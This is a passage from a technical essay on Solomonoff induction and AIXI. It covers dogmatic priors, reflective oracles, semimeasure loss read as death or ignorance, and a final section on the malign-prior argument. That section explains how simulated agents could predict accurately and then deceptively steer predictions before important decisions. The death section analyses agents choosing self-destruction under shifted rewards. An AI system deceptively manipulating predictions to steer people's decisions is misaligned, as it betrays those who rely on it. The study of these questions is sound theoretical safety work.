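The constant can matter a lot before then. A 300-bit difference changes a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of $2^{300}$, and some pairs of machines differ by far more. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2012), in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, asks whether the free choice of machine makes complexity subjective. One commenter answers with the invariance theorem. Another points out that a designer could give the simplest logical operation a gigabyte-long code and save the short codes for things we would call complicated. A third doubts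 that a simple-looking machine could be more than a few thousand bits from the "right" one, and may be right, but a difference of seven bits can be enough to make an agent go wrong.

### Actions the agent never tries

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. They construct two priors that exploit the fact, noted in the opening section, that AIXI never tests its beliefs about the actions it avoids.

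The indifference prior works on an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Say the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define a new machine $U'$ that treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask $s$. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action, and it then runs the rest of the program, $p$, as the old machine $U$ would:

$$U'(sp,\,a)=U(p,\ a\oplus s)$$

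All $2^m$ masks have the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the simulated world receives every possible sequence of $m$ actions with equal weight. Every plan therefore has the same expected reward. It is as if someone tossed a coin before each step to decide whether to cross the wires between two levers. The agent learns nothing about the next step from finding out that the wires were crossed last time. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

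This machine is contrived. All its programs are longer than $m$ bits, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. Prediction has a similar weakness, since a predictor whose shortest program is longer than $m$ bits is not guaranteed to make fewer than $m$ errors in its first $m$ predictions.

The dogmatic prior is more worrying, because it needs a much smaller change. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal prior over environments and $\pi$ any computable policy. Leike and Hutter define a world $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives zero reward forever, which they call hell. The new prior is

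$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so $\xi'$ is a universal prior too. And as long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give its observations the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. The weight on $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the weight on $\xi$ stays at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

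For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and let $\pi$ be the policy "always pull the left lever". The left lever gives a reward of 0.1 per round. The right lever would give 1, the highest possible reward, but the agent has never pulled it. The agent gives the hell world a weight of 1/1.01, or about 99 percent. If it pulls left, its expected average reward is about 0.1 under both parts of the prior. If it pulls right, the hell world adds nothing to its expected reward, and the ordinary prior adds at most 0.0099. Pulling left therefore looks at least ten times better, and it will look just as good after a million rounds. The agent would consider switching only if it expected less than about 0.01 per round from the left lever.

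Leike and Hutter calculate that running a program written for the original machine on the dogmatic one takes at most $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits, which is seven in this example. Seven extra bits would raise the limit on a predictor's total error by about five, but they make the agent permanently lose 90 percent of the reward it could have had.

The same trick works in many kinds of task. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will be right a third of the time, while an agent that guesses at random is right half the time. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it predicts well, because threats about later rewards don't affect its choices. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for any policy, even an uncomputable one, Leike and Hutter can choose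 a prior that makes it the only optimal policy.

Bayesian agents are safe from such priors in some smaller classes of worlds. In ergodic Markov decision processes, roughly worlds where the agent can always get back to any state, an increasingly far-sighted Bayesian agent learns to act optimally. These worlds contain no permanent hell, whereas a prior over all computable worlds has to include some worlds that do.

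### Is AIXI still optimal?

AIXI by definition maximizes expected reward averaged over its own prior, and Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence in 2007. Leike and Hutter show that the score depends almost entirely on the choice of machine. Suppose a new prior puts 99.9 percent of its weight on a world where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The remaining 0.1 percent goes to an ordinary universal prior, which makes the new prior universal too. An AIXI that still uses its original prior scores at most 0.001 under the new one, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Under another universal prior, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

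Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a result that seemed not to depend on the choice of machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later proved that this is true of every policy. If two policies differ, they choose different actions after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes the first policy's choice and 0 forever otherwise. The first policy does better in that environment, so the second cannot be at least as good everywhere. This argument works for any pair of policies, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action.

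They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. None of this proves that AIXI would behave badly on a machine that a sensible person might pick. But it does mean that a defender of AIXI has to say which machines are sensible, and nobody has found a good criterion. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. We could require short compilers to and from some reference machine, but then we have to choose the reference machine. The dogmatic machine might even pass that test. It is only seven bits away in one direction, and describing it on the original machine takes little more than a description of that machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$. (The choice of machine could also give an opening to simulators who want to steer the agent's predictions.)

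### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter attribute this problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start collecting them early, before it has learned much, so it relies on its prior and never gathers the evidence that would correct it. Several researchers have therefore designed agents that explore more than they would if they only maximized expected reward.

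Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Averaged over time, its expected reward converges to the best available from the situations it reaches, whatever universal machine it uses. In the lever example, it would eventually pull the right lever and discover that the threat was empty, despite having been 99 percent sure that doing so meant zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also means little if the agent falls into a trap where every action earns almost nothing, because the best available reward is then almost nothing and the agent meets the guarantee whatever it does.

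Another option is an optimistic agent, which acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its evidence has not ruled out. It would try the right lever because doing so yields a reward of 1 under some surviving hypothesis. A knowledge-seeking agent would try it too, because it values information about its world instead of reward. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts on it for a while. With the weights above, about one draw in a hundred would come from the ordinary prior, and under some of those hypotheses the agent would choose the right lever. A single nonzero reward would then refute the hell world.

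All these agents escape a false threat by testing it, and they would test a true one in the same way. If the right lever does lead to hell, only the dogmatic agent does well. An agent cannot know whether the threat is true without pulling the lever, unless it has a reason to give hell a low prior probability. That prior probability depends on the choice of machine.

### Averaging over all machines

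One commenter on Dai's post proposed averaging over every universal machine to avoid choosing one. Another replied that there are infinitely many machines, so the average needs a set of weights.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, works out what such an average would be. It starts with a hyperprior $\mathcal H$, a prior over universal machines, and mixes their Solomonoff priors $P_{U_i}$:

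$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x)$$

Young proves that these averages are exactly the Solomonoff priors we already had. A small example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose machine 1 gives hypotheses A and B weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and machine 2 gives them 1/8 and 1/2. If we weight the machines equally, A gets 5/16 and B gets 6/16, which is another prior over A and B that slightly favours B. If we weight machine 1 three times as heavily as machine 2, A gets 13/32 and B gets 10/32, so the average favours A. In general, multiplying out the weights turns an average of universal priors into one universal prior.

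The other half of the proof shows the converse, that with the right hyperprior, we can write any Solomonoff prior as an average over all universal machines. A dogmatic prior with computable ingredients is a Solomonoff prior on some machine, so averaging does not exclude it. A rule that excluded it would have to restrict the weights as well as the list of machines.

Young's construction does help with prediction from many separate examples. If independent sequences come from the same source, the agent can update its hyperprior after each one, shifting weight towards machines that suit the data. Suppose the hyperprior gives the machine that generates the data a weight of $2^{-50}$. Then the agent's total loss stays less than 50 bits above that of a predictor that uses the true machine, however many sequences it sees. Over a thousand sequences, that is an average of less than 0.05 bits each.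 This guarantee is useful for a predictor, but the data do not show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

### A box that seems to solve the halting problem

Suppose aliens give the agent a box that can apparently tell whether any given program eventually stops, which no program can do in general. The agent enters a program, and the box displays "halts" or "runs forever". The agent's checks have never contradicted the box, though running a program can confirm only a "halts" answer.

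A person might at first give the aliens' claim that the box is always right a very small probability and raise it after thousands of successful tests. A Solomonoff reasoner can't do this because no program produces the box's answers to every possible question. It gives the claim probability zero, and no evidence can raise that. Dai thinks a correct theory of induction should give such claims a small positive probability.

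Defenders of the Solomonoff prior reply that an agent using it hardly needs to believe that the box is always right. A commenter on Dai's post notes that "predict whatever the box says" is a computable strategy, because the box's answer is already part of the agent's history by the time the agent has to predict whether a program will halt. The Solomonoff predictor will learn to rely on the box, even though it is certain that the box will eventually make a mistake.

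The dominance inequality from the opening section also applies to predicting the box's answers before it gives them, because it holds for any data, whether or not a computable process produced them. In Young's restatement, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss in bits exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of the computable predictor's description. If that description takes 500 bits, the gap is at most 500 bits in total, or an average of at most 0.0005 bits per answer over a million answers.

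The Solomonoff predictor does much better than this suggests. Suppose the agent asks whether each of the first million programs on some standard list halts. A program can answer all of these questions correctly if it contains the number that halt, which takes about 20 bits. It runs all million in parallel until that many have halted, then prints "runs forever" for the rest. If its fixed instructions take 200 bits, the whole program takes about 220. By the argument used earlier for deterministic sources, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong answers then add up to at most about 150 over the million questions. Longer lists need longer counts, so the errors never stop, but they become rare.

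This is a strong defence of the prior as a predictor, but a weaker one for an agent deciding whether to buy the box, because that agent has not seen any answers yet. The amount it would pay depends on its prior, and if it doesn't buy the box, it may never learn whether the answers were worth the price.

Dai argues that any fixed formal language has this problem, however rich it is. We could weight hypotheses by the length of their descriptions in a system of logic powerful enough to describe a box that solves the halting problem. But Alfred Tarski proved that such a system cannot define truth for its own sentences, so it cannot describe a device that sorts those sentences into true and false. The claim that such a device works would again have probability zero.

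One commenter objects that no device could answer every question about its own universe, because somebody could ask it whether it will answer "no" to that very question, and either answer would be wrong. Dai resolves the objection by pointing out that the device only has to judge sentences of the logic, not sentences about the universe that contains it. Whether the gap matters in practice depends on physics, and current physical theories give little reason to expect such a device.

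### When the world contains another AIXI

AIXI is itself uncomputable, and as the opening section explained, it has no grain of truth in worlds that contain another AIXI. Two AIXIs that play a game repeatedly are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other, even though each could learn to predict any computable opponent.

Adding the missing opponent to the list does not fix this. Meulemans and colleagues describe two players who each have a list of policies the other might follow, and who each work out the best response to their own list. If player 1's best response is not on player 2's list, player 2 can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs, so its best response may change to a policy that is not on player 1's list. Player 1 then has to add that policy, and the process starts again. The players need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best responses of agents who reason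 with that class. Finding such a class is called the grain-of-truth problem.

An important result in game theory depends on players' beliefs containing a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, under this condition, Bayesian players in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone.

Giving every machine access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device like the aliens' box, doesn't solve the problem. An agent with the oracle can reason about ordinary programs, but to reason about other agents with the same oracle it would need a stronger one, and so on without end.

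In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this problem with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle, such as whether a machine's probability of printing 1 is greater than some number $p$. For some machines, an oracle that always gives the same answer will be wrong. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always prints 0, and if it always answers no, the machine always prints 1, so the oracle is wrong in both cases.

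The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. If it answers yes half the time, the machine prints 1 half the time, which is consistent. If the threshold is 0.7 instead, the oracle answers no 70 percent of the time, so the machine prints 1 with probability 0.7. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle answers all such queries consistently. Leike and others later showed that one such oracle is limit computable, as AIXI with a finite lifetime is, and used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds with other agents of its kind.

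### Agents that include themselves in the world

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues extended this approach to agents that are part of the world they reason about. AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the environment. Their embedded agent uses hypotheses about whole universes, each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. They prove that the agents' hypotheses include every universe made up of one or more of these agents and computable surroundings. Each agent's predictions therefore converge to the truth along the history it actually experiences, even while the other agents are learning too.

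A reflective universal inductor is a proposed new kind of oracle that avoids a problem with reflective oracles. When a machine runs forever without printing anything, a reflective oracle may assign the machine's missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, which affects the universal prior built on the oracle. The new oracle answers questions about a universal prior's predictions directly and leaves the missing probability out. However, all agents that use it must share one prior, and they can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they have to plan a finite number of steps ahead, though that number can grow over time. Both oracles are uncomputable, so a real system could at best approximate them.

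An agent may act differently if its hypotheses include the agent itself. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If the other player's choice is independent of the agent's, defecting always gains the agent 1. If the other player is an exact copy, they will choose alike, so cooperating gains 2. An agent that assigns probability $q$ to the copy hypothesis and $1-q$ to independence, and treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's, will cooperate when $2q>1-q$, or $q>1/3$. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's.

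The Solomonoff prior tends to give more weight to a universe with two copies of one agent than to a universe with two unrelated agents, because the first usually has a shorter description. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, the agent's policy is evidence about its environment on every universal machine, though the strength of the evidence depends on the machine.

Meulemans and colleagues' solution to the grain-of-truth problem does not remove dogmatic beliefs. They show that for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent thinks its own policy is best and never sees anything to contradict this. They also disprove a conjecture by Elliot Catt and colleagues about agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own later behaviour. The conjecture was that, with any reasonable class of hypotheses, such agents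 would learn to act as well as agents that plan over an unlimited future. Meulemans and colleagues give a counterexample by choosing a universal machine and a computable environment in which the agent never reaches its best policy, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses.

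## What should an agent make of the probability that the Solomonoff prior leaves unassigned?

Under the Solomonoff prior, the probabilities that the next bit is a 0 and that it is a 1 always add up to less than one. A predictor can mostly ignore the gap, but an agent needs a value for every possibility before it can work out an expected utility, and it is unclear what possibility the missing probability belongs to.

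### Programs that stop printing

Suppose a universal machine running on coin flips has printed some string $x$. It may go on to print a 0 or a 1, or it may never print again, because its program has halted or is stuck in a loop that produces no output. The probability that it never prints again is always positive, since for every $x$ there is a program that prints $x$ and then halts.

Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, gives a small example. The string 010 has probability 0.6, 0100 has 0.3 and 0101 has 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that the machine prints 010 and then nothing more. An assignment that allows such gaps is a semimeasure, and the size of the gap is the semimeasure loss:

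$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\nu(x0)-\nu(x1)$$

Once the agent has seen 010, it divides everything by 0.6. The next bit is then a 0 with probability 1/2 and a 1 with probability 1/6, which leaves 1/3 unassigned.

No algorithm can fix this by throwing out exactly the programs that stop printing. Suppose we could list exactly the programs that print forever. As in the opening section's argument against computable predictors, we could then write a program whose $n$th bit is the opposite of the $n$th program's $n$th bit. It would print forever, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every program there. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses the same argument for functions on whole numbers and explains why it fails once the list includes programs that stop printing. If the hundredth program never prints a hundredth bit, the new program waits for it forever and so also stops printing.

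We can define a prior that leaves out the programs that stop, even though we can't list the ones that never do. But *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that this prior is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's, because no algorithm produces estimates that converge to its values. Sterkenburg wonders whether that should matter. If we accept a predictor nobody can run, we might as well mix only the computable hypotheses that never stop, and get predictions whose probabilities add up to one.

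### The missing probability as a chance of death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the unassigned probability, called the semimeasure loss, as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. In the paper's framework, an agent is a rule for choosing an action after each observation. If no observation comes, the agent never acts again, and the paper calls this death.

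"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, and proves that this is equivalent to a more familiar model of death. In that model, instead of stopping, the environment sends a special "dead" observation with a reward of zero and repeats it forever. Every policy has the same expected reward in both models, because missing probability and zero rewards both add nothing to the sum. So even though nobody chose a value for death, the agent values it at zero.

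The equivalence holds only if the agent gets credit for rewards it earned before the end. Hutter's formula for AIXI, given in the opening section, gives no such credit if the world ends early, because its last sum covers only programs that output every observation and reward up to the final cycle. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the world ends. The second gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the world continues with no further rewards. An agent using the original formula chooses the second action. Weighting each reward by the probability that the agent survives to receive it fixes this. With this change, there is also a limit-computable version of AIXI with an infinite horizon that comes as close to the best expected reward as we like.

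If an agent values death at zero, subtracting the same amount from every reward can make it choose death. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has ten rounds left. It can work for 0.9 per round, or press a switch that ends the world immediately. Working is worth 9 and the switch is worth 0, so it works. If we subtract 1 from every reward, working is worth −1 and the switch is still worth 0, so the agent presses the switch. The same subtraction would normally leave the choice unchanged because every option would lose the same amount, but here the switch loses nothing because there are no rewards after the world ends.

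Martin and colleagues prove that any agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent will take any action that is certain to kill it. They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would try to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

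#### What the agent learns by surviving

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose each round in its world carries a 10 percent risk of death. The prior also includes a safe version of this world, which gives the same observations in the same proportions but carries no risk of death. Each round the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky world relative to the safe one by 0.9. If the odds start even, after 50 rounds they are about 194 to 1 in favour of the safe world, while the real risk is still 10 percent per round.

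Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect and find it counterintuitive, but it is less of a mistake than it sounds. If half a million agents start in each world, after 50 rounds about 2,600 are alive in the risky world and all half a million are alive in the safe one. If every survivor bets on being in the safe world, more than 99 percent are right, but those who are wrong are all in the risky world, where the mistake matters.

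They also prove that if AIXI survives forever, its estimate of its risk of death falls to zero in the limit. I put less weight on this result because if the true risk stays at 10 percent at every step, the probability of surviving forever is zero, so the limit almost never applies. Sterkenburg raises a similar doubt about what it means for predictions to converge when the true source may stop.

The agent learns nothing about a danger by avoiding it. In another of their examples, the agent can stay on a safe path or jump off a cliff. It stays on the path, where a world with a deadly cliff looks the same as one with a harmless cliff, so the relative probability it gives them never changes. It can become certain that it will live forever while still believing that a jump would kill it. The dogmatic beliefs in the previous section persisted because of the same lack of evidence, but here the agent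 is better off not testing its belief.

#### Does the loss track real danger?

Campbell argues that we should take termination seriously because real processes end. One of his examples, which he credits to the computer scientist Chris Wallace, is a process that prints data about each stable isotope in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208. A good predictor should be able to anticipate the end. A predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior can, because the prior gives positive weight to computable hypotheses that stop as well as to those that don't.

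That is a reason to have hypotheses about endings, but it does not show that the semimeasure loss is a good estimate of an agent's risk of destruction. In the informal post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Cole Wyeth argues that the loss can be high when there is no danger and low when the agent expects to be destroyed. A program is more likely to stop after a history that is easy to describe, such as $2^{20}$ identical sunrises, and most such histories have nothing to do with danger. An agent can also expect to be destroyed without expecting its observations to stop. For example, if something crushes a robot's camera, a reasonable hypothesis is that the robot will see black from then on.

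Sterkenburg adds that if endings matter, we can write them into the data. We could give the machine a third symbol that means "finished", and Campbell's isotope process would print it after lead-208. But some probability would still go unassigned, because some programs would get stuck without printing even that symbol, and no algorithm could find them all and add it.

### The missing probability as ignorance

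Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that when a program stops, the world continues, but the program no longer predicts what happens next. On this reading, the semimeasure represents the set of all probability distributions $p$ that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In Campbell's example, the probability that a 0 comes after 010 can be anything from 1/2 to 5/6, depending on how much of the missing third is assigned to the 0.

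An agent with a set of distributions needs a new way to calculate expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility $u$ is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

The agent evaluates an option by adding up, over every level $b$, the probability that utility will be at least $b$. With an ordinary probability distribution, the result is the usual expected value. With these semimeasures and a bounded utility, it is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set allows, so an agent that maximizes it chooses the option with the best worst case.

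Suppose the prior gives the bit after 010 a probability of 1/2 of being 0 and 1/6 of being 1, leaving 1/3 unassigned, and a bet pays \$6 for a 0 and \$12 for a 1. The agent is sure to get at least \$6 and has a guaranteed probability of only 1/6 of getting another \$6, so the bet is worth \$7. Assigning the whole missing third to 0 gives the same value. If the missing third were a chance of death, with nothing paid, the bet would be worth only $\tfrac12\times6+\tfrac16\times12$, or \$5.

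The two readings agree in the standard case, where rewards are never negative and zero is a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of total discounted reward then equals the value that Martin and colleagues' agent would calculate. They are equal because the worst possible outcome after a program stops producing output is a reward of zero forever, which is also the value assigned to death.

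The two interpretations lead to different decisions when zero is not the lowest reward. If we again subtract 1 from every reward, rewards run from −1 to 0, and the worst continuation drops with them, to −1 forever. In the example with the switch, working is then worth −1 and pressing the switch is worth −10, so the agent keeps working. Treating the gap as ignorance therefore prevents the change in rewards from making the agent suicidal. However, the agent may no longer avoid death for its own sake, as another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples shows.

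#### The perilous environment

In what they call the perilous environment, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 each round, and its reward is the number it chose. Action 1 is safe. Each time the agent takes action 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before the reward arrives. A reward in round $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. Always choosing action 1 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\times 1=1$$

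If the agent always chooses action 2, it receives the round-$t$ reward only if it has survived $t$ risks, which has probability $2^{-t}$. That policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\times 2\times 2^{-t}=2\sum_{t=1}^\infty 4^{-t}=\frac23$$

An agent that treats the stops as death therefore plays safe. An agent that treats them as ignorance assumes the worst possible reward in every remaining round, which is 1 here because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The environment first goes silent in round $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and rewards of 1 from then on are worth $2^{-(t-1)}$. In expectation, these rewards add 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, raising it to 4/3, so the agent now prefers that policy. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards, even if the environment never gave it, would bring the value back to 2/3 and make the agent play safe again, which is an uncomfortable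 thing for a decision to depend on.

#### Optimal policies and computability

Wyeth and Hutter's framework also covers agents that care about something other than rewards. They show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that very late events make very little difference to utility. Continuity also forces utility to be bounded here, so the result does not cover unbounded utilities. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button in round $t$. No policy is optimal, because waiting one more round always increases the reward, but never pressing the button earns nothing.

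Under the ignorance reading, if an algorithm can approximate the utility function and the semimeasure from below, it can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This reading assumes the worst about everything the programs have yet to print, so further output can only raise the estimate. The death reading can lose this property when rewards are negative. It counts a program that has stopped printing as worth zero from then on, so the estimate can fall if the program later prints a −1. The ignorance reading's advantage is modest, because the existing approximations to AIXI need only estimates that eventually converge.

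The weak point is the pessimism. Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to expect the worst where one knows nothing, although infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on sets of distributions, also assumes the worst. One commenter on Wyeth's post argues that an agent can't steer what it can't predict, so the results will probably be worse than it planned. That seems right, but it supports expecting mediocre outcomes, which are still much better than the worst possible ones.

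### Rescaling the rest

Solomonoff's own solution was to scale the remaining probabilities up until they sum to one:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

In Campbell's example, rescaling turns 1/2 and 1/6 into 3/4 and 1/4, so the bet is worth \$7.50. The agent ignores the programs that have stopped and relies on the rest. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that rescaling never lowers the probability of any string, so the normalized prior keeps the dominance property from the opening section and predicts just as well.

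Normalizing the Solomonoff prior, which redistributes the unassigned probability over the possible next bits, sometimes improves its predictions. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every even bit copies the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The normalized prior learns to predict the even bits, but on some of these sequences the original prior never becomes confident about them. A similar problem arises in labelling images, where the labels follow a pattern even if the choice of images does not.

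Their proof implies that the original prior's probability for the wrong bit also shrinks to zero. The prior still doesn't approach certainty about the right bit, because the missing probability remains. A predictor that only names the likelier bit would therefore do equally well with either prior. An agent that treats the missing probability as its chance of dying would do worse with the original prior, because it would keep expecting that it might die in a sequence that never ends.

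Normalization has its own drawbacks. We can no longer approximate the prior from below, only by estimates that may overshoot. Sterkenburg asks why, if we accept that, we would not simply mix all the measures that are computable in this weaker sense. There are also several ways to normalize, and they can give different probabilities. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses remain, one that predicts a 0 for certain and one that gives a 1 half the time and otherwise stops. Solomonoff's method gives a 0 probability 2/3. Normalizing each hypothesis before mixing them, which Wyeth suggests might be more natural, gives it 1/2. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes a third method, which rescales the probabilities of all strings of some fixed length, but then the probability of a shorter string depends on the length chosen.

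The main problem with normalization for an agent is that it hides any danger that appears only as a loss of probability. In the perilous environment, it makes the risky policy worth 2, twice as much as the safe one. An agent that trusts this value will get 2/3 on average if the stops really are deaths, when it could have had 1. But if the stops are only gaps in the agent's hypotheses, fearing them means settling for 1 instead of 2. The semimeasure is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from its prior whether the stops are deaths or gaps.

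A designer can avoid part of this dilemma by representing death explicitly, with its own observation and a chosen reward, as Martin and colleagues do in their second environment. Shifting all the rewards, including that one, would then leave the agent's choices unchanged. The designer would still need a rule for programs that stop producing output without sending that observation, but how strongly the agent avoids death would no longer depend on those programs alone.

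## Could agents inside simulated worlds steer the predictions of the Solomonoff prior?

Some programs in the Solomonoff prior simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent agents. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such agents could influence anyone who relies on the prior. They would predict accurately to keep their program's weight high, then give a false prediction when someone was about to act on it. A prior is malign if agents inside its hypotheses can steer its predictions this way.

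Most of the debate about this argument consists of blog posts and informal estimates. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts written between 2018 and 2025.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of a prediction that simulated agents might find worth manipulating. A person is going to think in a sealed room for a year and then send out their conclusions. The people outside don't want to wait, so they give a Solomonoff predictor the data from a sensor and ask what the person will say. If simulated agents control the prediction, they can choose the message that the people outside receive.

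### The argument

We can set out Christiano's argument as six premises.

1. A short program can run an entire universe. The Solomonoff prior penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time, so simulating billions of years costs nothing extra.
2. Some of these universes evolve agents with aims, who eventually gain control of much of their universe.
3. Some of these agents discover that their physics is simple. They infer that programs that run their universe and print data from some part of it have a lot of weight in the Solomonoff prior.
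4. They simulate other universes, or reason about them, to find people who are about to use the prior for an important decision. They also work out which parts of their own universe a short program might read.
5. In those places, they write the data that the predictor has already seen. A program that reads the data there has made no mistakes, so Bayes' rule does not rule it out.
6. Together, these programs have at least as much weight as the programs that describe the real source of the data.

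If all six are true, the agents can wait until the decision comes and then write whatever continuation suits them, and the predictor will give it a probability of at least one half.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates the third premise with a program whose output we could influence. It simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move the iron could choose what the program prints. This program is too long to have much weight in the prior, so agents who wanted influence would look for the parts of their universe that the shortest programs read.

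A program that predicts correctly and then turns malign need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, because it doesn't need an instruction to switch. For example, it could simply run a universe and print the state of one cell every thousand steps. The agents in that universe decide when to stop making the output accurate, so their plan adds nothing to the program's length.

Xu also explains why such a roundabout program might be the shortest one, using the example of a version of the programming language Python in which every letter must be typed ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's `exec` command runs quoted text as code. A program with 1,000 letters would take 10,000 characters to write directly, but only 1,044 if it were written in ordinary Python, put in quotation marks and passed to `exec`. Almost every short program in this language would therefore use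 `exec`, and any safety features that ordinary Python lacked would be useless. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs some data might work by simulating another universe.

### Counting the bits

Suppose the sensor is a camera. The direct hypothesis describes our universe and says where to find the camera in it. Its length in bits is

$$D=K(\text{physics})+K(\text{initial conditions})+K(\text{pointer to the camera})$$

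The pointer picks out one device on one planet at one time, and the bridge rule, discussed in the next section, converts what happens there into bits. Simulating only the Earth would shorten the pointer, but the program would then have to list the Earth's starting state. Charlie Steiner, another participant in the debate, estimates that the Earth has about $10^{51}$ electrons, while a lifetime of human sense data is only about $10^{16}$ bits. The laws and initial state of a whole universe might take just a few hundred bits.

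The simulation hypothesis describes the agents' universe and the place where the program reads its output:

$$S=K(\text{their physics})+K(\text{their initial conditions})+K(\text{output channel})+\log_2\frac1p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agents write this particular camera's data into that channel. If the program uses random bits to determine what happens in their universe, it needs about $\log_2(1/p)$ of them to get this outcome. Both hypotheses fit everything the predictor has seen, so the odds in favour of the simulation hypothesis are $2^{D-S}$ to 1.

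As an invented example, suppose our universe takes 300 bits to describe and the pointer to the camera takes 1,000, so $D$ is 1,300. The agents' universe also takes 300 bits, and its output channel takes 100. If the agents picked data streams at random according to the prior, they would pick this camera's stream with probability $2^{-1300}$, which adds 1,300 bits to $S$. Then $S$ would be $300 + 100 + 1{,}300 = 1{,}700$ bits, and the prior would favor the direct hypothesis by a factor of $2^{400}$.

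But the agents care only about data that somebody feeds to a Solomonoff predictor before an important decision. Suppose such data streams have one part in $2^{500}$ of the total weight. By ignoring all the others, the agents become $2^{500}$ times as likely to choose this camera. That reduces $S$ to 1,200, so the simulation hypothesis wins by a factor of $2^{100}$. If the streams they care about had one part in $2^{300}$ of the weight, $S$ would be 1,400 and the direct hypothesis would win by the same factor. The agents succeed only if being selective reduces $S$ by more than the 400 bits it takes to describe their universe and its channel.

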